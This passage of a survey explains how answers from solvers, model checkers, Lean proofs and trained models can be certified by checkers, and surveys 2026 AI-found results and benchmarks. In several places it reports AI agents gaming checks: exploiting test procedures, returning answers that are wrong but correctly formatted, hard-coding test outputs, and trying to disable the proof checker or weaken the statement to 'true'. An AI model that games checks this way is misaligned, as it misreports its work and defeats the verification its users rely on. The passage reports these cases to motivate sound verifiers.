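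None of these checkers confirms that the formula expresses the original question. *Certified computations on no-three-in-line problems* (2026), which studies points in a cube, notes that a SAT proof checker has no information about cubes or lines, so it would miss a mistake in the translation into a formula. Heule didn't verify his translation either, because it took only a dozen lines of simple code. Szeider recommends writing the translation in Lean and proving it correct there. People would then still have to check the statement of the problem.

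### Solvers written by a language model

If the checker is sound, the solver can come from any source, including an AI system. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol write a separate SAT solver for each of 189 families of formulas. The agent could use 80% of a family's formulas while writing the solver, and the researchers tested the solver on the rest. A solver cost $37 on average and took about an hour and a half to produce.

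Many of these solvers don't use standard SAT methods. One recognises formulas that describe rooks on a chessboard and proves there are more rooks than the rows can hold. It would be useless on other formulas, and nobody has verified its code. But the check would reject a wrong answer, so a user can run the solver safely and switch to an ordinary one if it fails.

On average, the new solvers were 12 times as fast as the best of four past competition winners on each family, or 5 times as fast once checking was included. Test suites would take less computation to run, but Green and colleagues cite cases in which agents exploited the test procedure or replaced a complete search with an approximation that returned wrong answers in the right format.

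This is close to a self-proving model, except that the model writes a program that produces the proofs, instead of producing each proof itself. It works because SAT researchers had already spent years developing proof formats and checkers.

### A model checker that answers questions

A model checker decides whether a design meets a requirement in every situation the design can reach. For a traffic-light controller, a typical requirement is that the lights never show green in both directions. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) presents the first model checker that certifies its answers with an interactive proof.

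To check whether a system can always reach a goal, iSMC starts with the states that meet the goal, adds every state that leads to them in one step, and repeats until no new states appear. It stores these sets as compact diagrams, which can still be very large. The prover then sends the verifier a list of its operations, along with assertions such as "the last two sets are equal" and "no starting state lies outside the final set".

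The verifier never builds the sets. As in the sumcheck protocol, both parties treat each set as a polynomial, so "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. To check that two sets are equal, the verifier requests both polynomials' values at a random point. It then works back through the list of operations, replacing each claim with claims about earlier sets, until only single variables remain. The arithmetic is mod 2⁶¹ − 1, and the chance of accepting a wrong answer stayed below about 1 in 4 million in every experiment.

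Czerner and colleagues measured the costs on 53 benchmark problems that iSMC could finish within 15 minutes:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Solving time, compared with NuSMV, a model checker without certificates | 5.84 times as long on average |
| Solving and proving, compared with iSMC's solving alone | 2.00 times as long on average |
| Verifying, compared with the prover's work | 33.4 times as fast on average |
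| Longest verification | 3.6 seconds |

Multiplying the first two averages suggests that a certified answer takes roughly 12 times as long as an uncertified one from NuSMV. The user's own computer does very little of this work, so the system would suit someone who rents an untrusted server. The verifier's time grows with the length of the list of operations. In the worst case this list is exponentially long, but it is usually much shorter than the computation it describes.

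Czerner and colleagues also describe a version that saves memory by reversing the order of the questions. It is sound only if the prover forgets each question before answering the next. That assumption may be reasonable for a server that might have bugs, but a dishonest prover could remember the earlier questions and cheat.

### Every program in principle

McConnell and colleagues proved that every deterministic program that works on all inputs and can be formally proved correct has a certifying version that is slower by at most a constant factor. The certificate consists of the program's code, the correctness proof and a record of the run. The checker examines the proof, then replays the run to confirm the output.

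This is little help in practice. Programmers mostly want certificates because they have no correctness proof, and replaying the run takes about as much work as running the program. McConnell and colleagues agree that the construction is "not a practical way of constructing certifying algorithms", though they find it encouraging for anyone looking for a better certificate.

Some tasks that only have to be solved for certain inputs have no certifying algorithm. One is to run any given program on any given input, provided that the program eventually stops. For every program and input, a certifying algorithm would have to return either the output with a proof that it is correct or a proof that the program never stops. It would therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

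### Where short certificates are missing

Many practical questions, such as whether a delivery route is the shortest possible or a circuit is the smallest for its function, have no known short certificate that covers every case. Nobody knows a short certificate that two graphs are not isomorphic either, although the verifier that shuffles labels can check this with a few questions. Short certificates can also be slow to find. In 2010, the fastest certifying test of whether a network stays connected after losing any two points took time proportional to the square of the network's size, while the fastest ordinary test took linear time.

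Particular cases are often easier than the worst case. Solvers regularly prove that formulas with millions of variables have no solution, because formulas from real problems have structure the solver can use. The length of a proof also depends on the reasoning its format allows, so a better format can provide short certificates where there were none before. For example, standard SAT methods can need exponentially long proofs for constraints on whether sums are odd or even, while ordinary algebra settles them quickly.

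All these successes come from problems that somebody had already defined exactly, so they are weak evidence of how much other work could have certificates. Green and colleagues chose SAT partly because its answers are checkable. They suggest compression as another candidate, which is easy to check by decompressing the file and comparing it with the original. They contrast this with an operating system, which has a huge codebase and an informal specification. An agent might write a faster operating system, but they know of no way to check that it is correct.

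## Proof assistants and the record of machine-found mathematics

Proof assistants accept proofs in a much richer language than SAT proof logs, which can only express facts about variables that are true or false. This language covers nearly all of mathematics, so one program can be the verifier for number theory, geometry and calculus. Among proof assistants, mathematicians mostly use Lean, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013.

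### A proof that a program can check

In most programming languages every value has a type. The value 46, for example, has the type Nat, for "natural number". In Lean a mathematical statement is also a type, and its values are its proofs. To prove a statement, an author writes an expression, called a term, that has the statement as its type. This theorem states that 92 is even:

```
theorem even92 : ∃ k : Nat, 92 = 2 * k := ⟨46, rfl⟩
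```

The statement, which comes before the `:=`, is that 92 = 2k for some natural number k. The proof after it pairs the number 46 with `rfl`, a proof that two expressions are equal because they compute to the same value. A small program called the kernel substitutes 46 for k, computes that 2·46 is 92, and accepts the proof. If the number were 45, the kernel would get 90 and reject the proof.

A statement about every case needs a function as its proof:

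```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

This theorem states that for any statements p and q, "p and q" implies "q and p". A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. The function takes such a pair, h, and returns its two parts in the opposite order. The kernel checks that h.2 has type q and h.1 has type p, so the new pair has type "q and p", as the theorem requires. This one check covers every p and q without testing any examples.

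Large proofs would be tedious to write this way, so authors use tactics, which are commands that search for a term. A sample proof on Lean's homepage shows that every number n above 1 has a prime factor. Either n is prime, and so is its own prime factor, or it has a smaller divisor above 1, to which the proof applies the same theorem again. A tactic called `grind` fills in most of the details. It may try many dead ends, but the kernel receives only the finished term, so a bug in `grind` can't get a false theorem accepted, and neither can an error by a language model that wrote the proof. The time the kernel takes depends on the term, not on how long the search took.

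### What the user has to trust

A bug in the kernel could let a false theorem through. To guard against this, users can export a finished proof to a plain file and run other checkers on it. The official kernel is written in C++, the checker nanoda in Rust, and the checker lean4lean in Lean, so they are unlikely to share a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) counts 36 checkers in a public comparison. Researchers found and fixed several flaws in these checkers in 2026, partly because AI models had become good at finding bugs.

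Breitner responded by looking for a checker that could be proved sound. He began with one that used set theory to justify every step, much as a certifying algorithm justifies every answer, but it was too slow to be practical. He then wrote con-leche, which has a single correctness proof that covers every run. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that con-leche and a similar checker, con-ron, cannot accept a false proof unless set theory itself is at fault. This also answers doubts about Lean's logic. The remaining risk is the ordinary one that a compiler or processor runs the checker incorrectly.

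Lean proofs normally rest on three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4. The third lets them pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. An author could add a further axiom, even one that asserts the theorem itself, or use the keyword `sorry` to leave a gap in the proof. An author can also run a long calculation as compiled code and accept the result unchecked, so the reader has to trust the compiler too. All of these appear in the list of axioms a theorem depends on, which anyone can print with one command.

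The reader also has to trust the definitions. A theorem about primes is only about primes if its definition of "prime" is right. This applies to the definitions in the statement and any they depend on, but not to those that appear only in the proof. Most authors take their definitions from Mathlib, a shared library that experts review. Hales says it has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. To check an untrusted proof, someone else can write the statement with the proof left blank, and a tool called comparator confirms that the author proved exactly that statement. The tool can't check whether the statement expresses what people meant by it.

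### From 20 work-years to 11 days

Formal proofs used to take enormous effort. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In July 2024, after people had translated the problems into Lean, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved three of the six from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, taking up to three days on some of them. By January 2026, a system built on general-purpose language models had proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, as Liu (2026) announced in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*.

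AI systems then began to formalise known research theorems. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and caught several false ones early by checking one another's work. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a formalisation of a more modern proof, noted in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the agents' proof completed a 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges.

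In August OpenAI published Lean proofs for ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. In September it published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. In October it released 722 papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), also by Buzzard, reports that about 45% of them came with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. But the Lean code that comes with a paper doesn't always prove the paper's main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't even state the main theorem.

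### The results of November and December 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had discovered with Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the release consisted of Lean source code and a four-page note, with no paper. The code has 17 million lines, nearly seven times as many as Mathlib. Reading it at one line a second would take more than six months without a break.

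*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by pengowray, maps the code's 175,187 files and shows that two short ones contain the whole claim, so nobody has to read all the code to know that the hypothesis is true. Mathlib already contained the hypothesis, and experts had checked the definition there before anyone had a proof.

On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) published results from several checkers in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. con-leche accepted the full proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they didn't support one of the types in it. That was a failure of completeness, not soundness, and a newer version of con-leche fixed it. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the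 proof. They ran the checkers on an exported file, which contains no code to execute, so malicious code in the source could not interfere.

A linear operator transforms the vectors of a space. In a complex space of finite dimension two or more, every linear operator maps some line through the origin into itself. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample that an internal Claude model had found, with a Lean proof of only 3,753 lines.

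Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes a rebuild of this proof that three separate kernels accepted. The proof uses only the three standard axioms and doesn't rely on the compiler. When the auditors removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the claim false, Lean rejected the proof. They published no checking time. The exported file is about 1/156 the size of the one for the Riemann hypothesis, so if time grows in proportion to size, nanoda would need about 15 minutes on a single thread.

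OpenAI's 24 November result on the Fourier transform concerns how many operations it takes to split a signal into frequencies. The standard method takes on the order of N log N operations for N samples. The theorem covers circuits in which each gate forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Such circuits need at least on the order of N·√(log N) gates, and only very slightly more are enough. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the Lean proof covers both bounds but not a corollary about multiplying polynomials. The blogger Ikesan rebuilt the proof on an Apple M1 Max computer in about four hours, and Lean's kernel accepted it. When Ikesan changed the exponent of the logarithm from 1/2 to 1/3, the check failed. The theorem counts gates and ignores memory access, so it may not make any real program faster.

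In the same release, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that two kernels accepted the proof.

DeepMind's result concerns number systems in which factorisation is not unique. Among the numbers a + b√−5, for example, 6 is both 2·3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and in the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted its statistics. DeepMind proved one of their predictions, that the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields (the systems with square roots of negative numbers) have on average exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is trivial. Cogentic, a system of AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4, found the proof under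 the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

The main theorems have Lean proofs with no extra axioms, but other people need the code to check them. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that DeepMind had not yet released the code on 3 December, the day after the announcement.

| Result | Who found it | What Lean checked | Published checking time |
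|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude | the hypothesis and four related theorems | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| Invariant subspace problem | an internal Claude model | the counterexample on Hilbert space | none |
| Fourier transform | OpenAI | the upper and lower bounds | about 4 hours to build |
| Matrix multiplication | OpenAI | the exponent 9/4 | none |
| A case of Cohen–Lenstra | DeepMind's Cogentic with Pagano | the main theorems | none |

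### How far this fits the self-proving definition

Lean's kernel is fixed before the prover starts, and its soundness error is zero if it has no bugs. Mathematics as a whole still doesn't fit the definition by Amit and colleagues, which requires a proof for every input and a verifier that runs in time polynomial in the input's length. Gödel showed that any consistent and usable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Proofs can also be far longer than the statements they prove. The Riemann hypothesis takes about a line to state, and its exported proof fills 61.6 gigabytes.

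A narrower question does fit, namely whether a statement has a proof that the kernel accepts within a given number of steps. A proof is then a certificate for "yes", like the route in the Hamiltonian path problem. The limit has to cover steps as well as length, because a short proof can require the kernel to do a long calculation. In Sutherland's tests, five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit for this reason and passed once he raised it.

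Verifiability, the share of inputs on which a model's answer and proof pass, is harder to determine because it requires a stated distribution of problems, and AI companies usually choose the problems and announce the ones their models solved. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten August results, and points out that it didn't say how many other problems it spent that much on without solving them. (OpenAI's own wording, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, could also mean $2,000 for all ten.) At $2,000 per problem, if the model attempted only those ten, its Verifiability on the list was 100% and each solution cost $2,000. If it attempted 1,000, the ten proofs are just as sound, but its Verifiability was 1% and each solution cost about $200,000.

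Fixed problem sets avoid this selection, but they are small or unrepresentative. A system that solves 78% of Putnam problems would get all 12 right about one time in 20, even if the 12 were a random sample. Lean's public leaderboard is larger, and its top system, Axiom Prover, has solved 264 problems. But the leaderboard's organisers look for hard problems that have usually been solved already and can be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions. The score is therefore not an estimate of how often the system would succeed on the questions mathematicians are working on now.

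### Fields whose definitions are missing

Alpöge could use a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, but Mathlib lacks the definitions needed to state the main problems of other fields. The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, relates the shape of certain spaces to the equations that define them. Buzzard reports on Xena that a current attempt to state it in Lean needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Even if an AI-written proof of the conjecture passed every kernel, somebody would still have to read those lines to know what it proved.

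Axiom's system has proved in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library, including those of 26 exceptional groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't have yet. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who says they have checked those definitions carefully, and he considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. That makes sense for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, since a wrong list of groups would probably have made the statement false and so impossible to prove. For an open problem, a proof is weaker evidence that the definitions are right, because a mistake in them might have made the problem easy.

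### What formalising costs

Formalisation has become much cheaper but can still cost thousands of dollars. Reservoir, Lean's package index, has figures for two AI-written formalisations from 2026. One took 10 days and about $6,300 for 10,445 lines, or 60 cents a line. The other, of a theorem by Alexander Grothendieck, took 35 days and about $15,000 for 5,061 lines, or $3 a line. Anthropic says the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used about six billion output tokens, which is roughly 460 per line of the final version.

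AI-written proofs also tend to be long, so the people who check them need more computing resources. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Checking an exported proof is easier, but con-leche still needs about 50 gigabytes of memory for the Riemann hypothesis. A university can manage this, but most people with a laptop have to rely on someone else's run. Pruning helps by shortening the proofs. Hales describes an AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

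### What a checked proof leaves out

A proof assistant's kernel would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same way it checks a proof that 92 is even. It doesn't measure whether a theorem matters, so people have to choose which statements are worth proving. A model trained only to get theorems accepted could produce trivial ones forever.

A checked proof may not help anyone understand the theorem either. Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists (2026) point out in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the value of formalising a theorem nobody doubted lies in what mathematicians can do with the result. A team working on sphere packing in eight dimensions received AI-written code for its theorem and found it easier to start again than to clean the code up. Avigad and colleagues expect the Fermat code to have little lasting use as well. They value the Navier–Stokes proof more because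 the Lean version settled whether a new result was right, though they find most of the written proof incomprehensible.

The Lean version doesn't show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, compared the two and found that they don't correspond. An AI system can change the argument while producing code that Lean will accept, and the kernel has no access to the original text. The theorem is still true, but a mathematician who borrows a step from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program ever stops.

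Some AI-found results have come with better explanations. Avigad and colleagues praise an August result about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic (2026) published it with a paper, a formal proof, a shorter informal version and Claude's account of how it arrived at the result. Other mathematicians have since built on it. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already explained the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem step by step. The Riemann hypothesis result will probably take longer to explain, because readers have to start from 17 million lines of code.

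## Experiments in training models to give answers with certificates

Unlike announcements of new theorems, controlled experiments can show how often a model proves its answers, because researchers set the distribution of problems beforehand and count the failures.

### The greatest common divisor study

Amit and colleagues trained small transformers, each with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. They drew the numbers log-uniformly, so a number between 10 and 100 was about as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000. The models started from random weights and trained only on this task. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 new pairs, using the verifier that requires two multipliers, such as (−11, 13) for 92 and 78.

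They compared three ways of teaching a model to supply the multipliers:

- Transcript learning: an honest prover, here Euclid's algorithm, produces examples that each contain an input, its answer and a proof that the verifier accepts. The model learns to continue the input with the answer and proof, much as a language model learns to continue a text.
- Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback: the model trains on its own accepted proofs, so this only works if the verifier already accepts some.
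- Annotated transcript learning: the examples also show the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm before the proof. The model writes out such steps for new inputs too, and a simple program removes them before the verifier checks the proof.

| Training | Correct answers | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | no proofs |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
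| Transcripts with worked steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

For about 38% of the pairs, the model trained on plain transcripts gave the right answer but failed to prove it. One likely reason is that the divisor is much easier to guess than the multipliers. Two large random numbers have no common factor above 1 about 61% of the time, so the answer is often 1. The researchers also wrote the numbers in base 210, which is 2·3·5·7. The last digit in that base shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, just as the last decimal digit shows whether it is divisible by 2 or 5. François Charton had found earlier that transformers learn this kind of shortcut.

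Such shortcuts don't produce a proof, because the model has to get every digit of the multipliers right. For 92 and 78, the multipliers (−11, 13) and (28, −33) both work, but (−11, 12) gives −76 instead of the greatest common divisor, 2.

The verifier rejected 39.7% of the plain transcript model's answers, and about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. With worked steps, it rejected only 4%, of which about two thirds were correct. A user who discarded every rejected answer would be safe, but would mostly discard correct answers.

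The worked steps did more than teach the model to copy Euclid's algorithm. A model that had seen only the first few steps and could only copy them would fail on any pair of numbers that needs more. Amit and colleagues calculated how many pairs such a model could prove its answers for, and their models exceeded that limit at every number of steps tested.

Each training run with worked steps also took only about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, while the reinforcement learning run took more than a month. That run started from a weaker model than the one in the table (the paper gives the weaker model's Verifiability as 40% in one place and 48% in another), so reinforcement learning helped more than the table suggests.

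Amit and colleagues also proved that transcript learning reaches any achievable level of Verifiability, given enough examples, if the training objective has a convenient shape that it generally lacks for neural networks. In the experiment, the longer transcripts with worked steps were easier to learn, even though the theorem's bound on the number of examples needed grows with the square of the proof's length. The bound is only an upper limit, so longer proofs do not necessarily need more examples.

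### Certificates that nobody knows how to compute

Euclid's algorithm already solves the GCD problem and supplies the proof. A trained prover is more useful where a certificate is easy to check but no general method finds one. One example is proving the stability of a dynamical system, which is a set of equations for how some quantities change over time. A system is stable around a resting point if it stays close whenever it starts close enough. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that stability can be proved with an energy-like function, here called E, that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system moves.

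For example, suppose x changes at the rate −x + y, and y at the rate −x − y. Take E = x² + y². Its rate of change is

2x(−x + y) + 2y(−x − y) = −2x² − 2y²,

which is never positive, so the system is stable. The check takes one line of algebra, but mathematicians can find Lyapunov functions systematically only in a few special cases.

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a transformer to read a system's equations and write a formula for E. They needed many solved examples, which nobody could compute directly, so they chose E first and built a system to fit it. The system above can be built this way from E = x² + y². E falls fastest in the direction (−x, −y), and the sideways direction (y, −x) leaves it unchanged. Adding the two gives (−x + y, −x − y). The real procedure uses random functions and several sideways terms, then simplifies the equations, which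 hides how they were made.

Building problems from their solutions can bias the training data. The problem may reveal its solution, as a polynomial written (X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7) reveals its roots, and the model then learns to undo the construction. The constructed systems may also differ from the ones people want to solve. Alfarano and colleagues tested this by allowing a model 50 guesses per system. It solved nearly all new systems from the generator it had trained on, but only 73% of systems that a conventional solver had handled. It solved 35% of a third set, which required a weaker certificate that may also be zero away from the resting point. Adding 300 examples from the third set to the million constructed ones raised the 73% to 83% and the 35% to 89%.

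They then tried random systems, after removing some that were obviously unstable:

| Random systems | Transformer | Best earlier method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | 11.8% | 4.3% |
| Polynomial, 2 to 5 equations | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Non-polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | 12.7% | 3.5% |

Adding 1,000 of the model's own verified solutions to its training data raised its scores on fresh polynomial systems from 11.7% to 13.5% and from 9.6% to 11.9%. This is close to reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, since the added solutions are model outputs that passed the checker. Nobody knows how many of these systems are stable, so a perfect prover might not score much higher.

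The checkers were slower and less complete than the one for the GCD. For polynomial systems, a solver tries to write the rate at which E falls as a sum of squares, like 2x² + 2y² above, which can't be negative. For other systems, the researchers used a numerical check and a second solver. The second solver covers only a chosen ball around the resting point, so it doesn't certify stability from every starting point, which was the goal. With a ten-minute limit, the two solvers ran out of time on 10% and 17% of functions that were correct by construction. Alfarano and colleagues counted these timeouts as failures, so the true scores may be higher.

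*A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) criticises the transformer method as a local search and proposes searching for a globally optimal formula instead. The difference matters only when the transformer finds no valid certificate, because that failure isn't evidence that the system is unstable.

Amit and colleagues suggest building training data backwards for large primes as well. The factors of p − 1 help certify that p is prime, but finding them can be very hard. It is much easier to choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues give the same warning about bias and recommend varied generators and tests on problems from other sources.

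### Programs with machine-checked proofs

Software has a much larger supply of useful problems. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines "vericoding" as writing a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. One of its problems is to write a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires that the result contain only 0s and 1s and that its value equal the sum of the inputs. A proof covers numbers of every length, which no set of tests could do.

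*AlgoVeri* (2026) is a benchmark that sets the same classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus (which checks Rust programs), and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, the model adds hints to the program, such as a fact that stays true throughout a loop, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. *AlgoVeri* calls some of these hints "ghost" instructions because they don't affect the running program. In Lean, the model writes the proof using tactics, and the kernel checks the result.

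In September 2025 nine models together solved 82% of the Dafny problems, 44% of the Verus problems and 27% of the Lean problems, counting a problem as solved if any model solved it. Bursuc and colleagues think Verus was harder partly because Rust's fixed-size numbers can overflow. They attribute the low Lean score mainly to training on mathematical proofs rather than programs. Their set-up also gave a model feedback from the proof checker only a few times per problem, whereas a person writing Lean sees it continuously.

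The Lean scores have since risen sharply. VERINA, a set of 189 Lean problems, had a best score of 4.9% when it came out in 2025. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) resolved all 189 with a team of agents running Claude Fable 5, which had no extra training for the task. For each problem, the agents proved either that the program meets its specification or that it doesn't. An earlier system from Harmonic had proved 160 and refuted 23, so at most 166 of the programs meet their specifications, unless someone has changed the problems since.

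The agents also had less to do than the models in the 2025 test, because VERINA supplied the program and they wrote only the proof. CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems, tests the whole process. The model writes a specification from an English description, proves it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person, then writes a program and proves that it meets the hidden specification. The best original result was one problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, reached 59 with Claude Opus 4.6. When they skipped the first stage and gave the model the human-written specification, their best system completed 105. They judged only 78 of the 161 problems sound, because about half of CLEVER's specifications are arguably wrong, and the system completed 72 of those 78.

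| Problems | Language | Who wrote the specifications | What the model wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny | people and language models | program and proof | 82%; best single model 68% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Verus | people and language models | program and proof | 44%; best single model 31% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Lean | people and language models | program and proof | 27%; best single model 18% |
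| CLEVER, in Sosso and colleagues | Lean | people | program and proof | 105 of 161 |
| CLEVER, in Ganguly and colleagues | Lean | people | proof | 113 of 143 resolved |
| VERINA, in Ganguly and colleagues | Lean | people | proof | 189 of 189 resolved |
| AEGIS, in Ganguly and colleagues | Lean | a language model | proof | 1,054 of 2,000 proved |

The Dafny and Verus figures are more than a year old and probably far below what current models can do. In 2025, the best model could prove 89% of the programs in an older Dafny set correct, up from 68% a year earlier, though it was given the programs and didn't have to write them.

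Bursuc and colleagues took many specifications from existing benchmarks and used language models to translate them between languages. They also had models write specifications from English descriptions and software documentation. The specifications vary in quality, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) kept only 423 of the Lean problems for its re-run.

AEGIS, in the last row of the table, was meant to be harder. Ganguly and colleagues had a model write Rust solutions to programming puzzles and translated them automatically into Lean, including details such as overflow. Another model then wrote statements about each program, and agents had 30 minutes to prove each statement. They proved 84% of the statements about edge cases but only 31% of those that gave a program's full contract. Some of the unproved statements may be false, so these scores may understate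 what the agents can do.

Most of these problems concern a single short function. *P³* (2026) moves closer to ordinary programming with a Lean benchmark based on real GitHub libraries, though it still supplies the specifications. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) uses an existing program as the specification. The model writes a faster version and proves that it gives the same output on every valid input. This could suit the many companies that have working code but no formal description of what it should do, though the faster version would also reproduce any bugs in the original.

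### Verifiable rewards and sound verifiers

In November 2024, Nathan Lambert and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in their work on the Tülu 3 language models. The model answers a question, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces the answers that pass. Other researchers soon applied RLVR to medicine, computer vision and robotics. Amit and colleagues say that RLVR implements the method they had published in May 2024, with an added penalty for moving too far from the original model.

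Training for self-proving models and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) both use a program's check to decide what to reinforce, and RLVR has shown that this works on full-size language models. But a self-proving model also needs a verifier whose acceptance guarantees that the answer is right. Paradise, one of the inventors of self-proving models, told students in March 2026 that the verifiers used so far "have rarely been provably sound".

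Many checkers in RLVR compare the model's final answer with a stored one. This works well in training if the stored answers are right. But when Bob asks a new algebra question, there is no stored answer, so he again has to rely on the model's average score. Answer matching also rewards lucky guesses, which pass half the time on yes-or-no questions.

Answer matching can also hide what the model still has to learn. In the GCD study, it would have given the plain transcript model full marks on 98.8% of inputs, leaving almost nothing to improve. The sound verifier accepted only 60.3%, so training could still reward better proofs.

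For programs, the usual substitute for a proof is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. If the tests are fixed and the model can get access to them, it can write a program that only returns stored copies of the expected outputs. That program always passes, so the soundness error is 1 against a prover with access to the tests. Bursuc and colleagues hid the tests from their models for this reason. Ganguly and colleagues add that rewarding a model for passing tests can teach it to exploit the test software.

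A proof checker doesn't remove this problem if the model can change what it has to prove. Bursuc and colleagues had to block attempts to switch off the checker or replace the required condition with "true". Ganguly and colleagues freeze the statement before the agents start and run comparator on the finished proof. With these precautions, the verifier that supplies the reward in training can also check each answer for the user afterwards.

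### One model for each verifier

Amit and colleagues acknowledge that their methods require a separate model for every task. Their GCD model can only prove GCD answers, and a model for another task would need its own verifier and training data. A proof assistant avoids much of this, because the statement to prove is part of the input and the same kernel checks every proof. For example, the agents that resolved VERINA ran on a general-purpose model.

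Paradise lists several projects that were under way in March 2026. He and Thomas Bourgeat were working on small Lean-based languages, each designed for one kind of task, which could give self-proving models verifiers that are both practical and sound. The goal of another project was a universal prover that would receive the verifier's code along with the question and could convince any verifier in some broad class. Paradise also hopes to find a counterpart of the VC dimension for self-proving models, a single number for each proof system that would determine how many examples a model needs to learn to prove its answers.

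## Experiments with learned verifiers on natural-language answers

Proof checkers, unit tests and stored answers all need something precise to check against. An argument written in ordinary English often doesn't provide that, so AI developers use learned verifiers, which can read any text but have no proof of soundness.

### Training a prover and a verifier together

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed letting two neural networks work out how one can prove answers to the other. Training rewards the weaker network, the verifier, for answering yes-or-no questions correctly. It rewards the stronger one, the prover, whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong.

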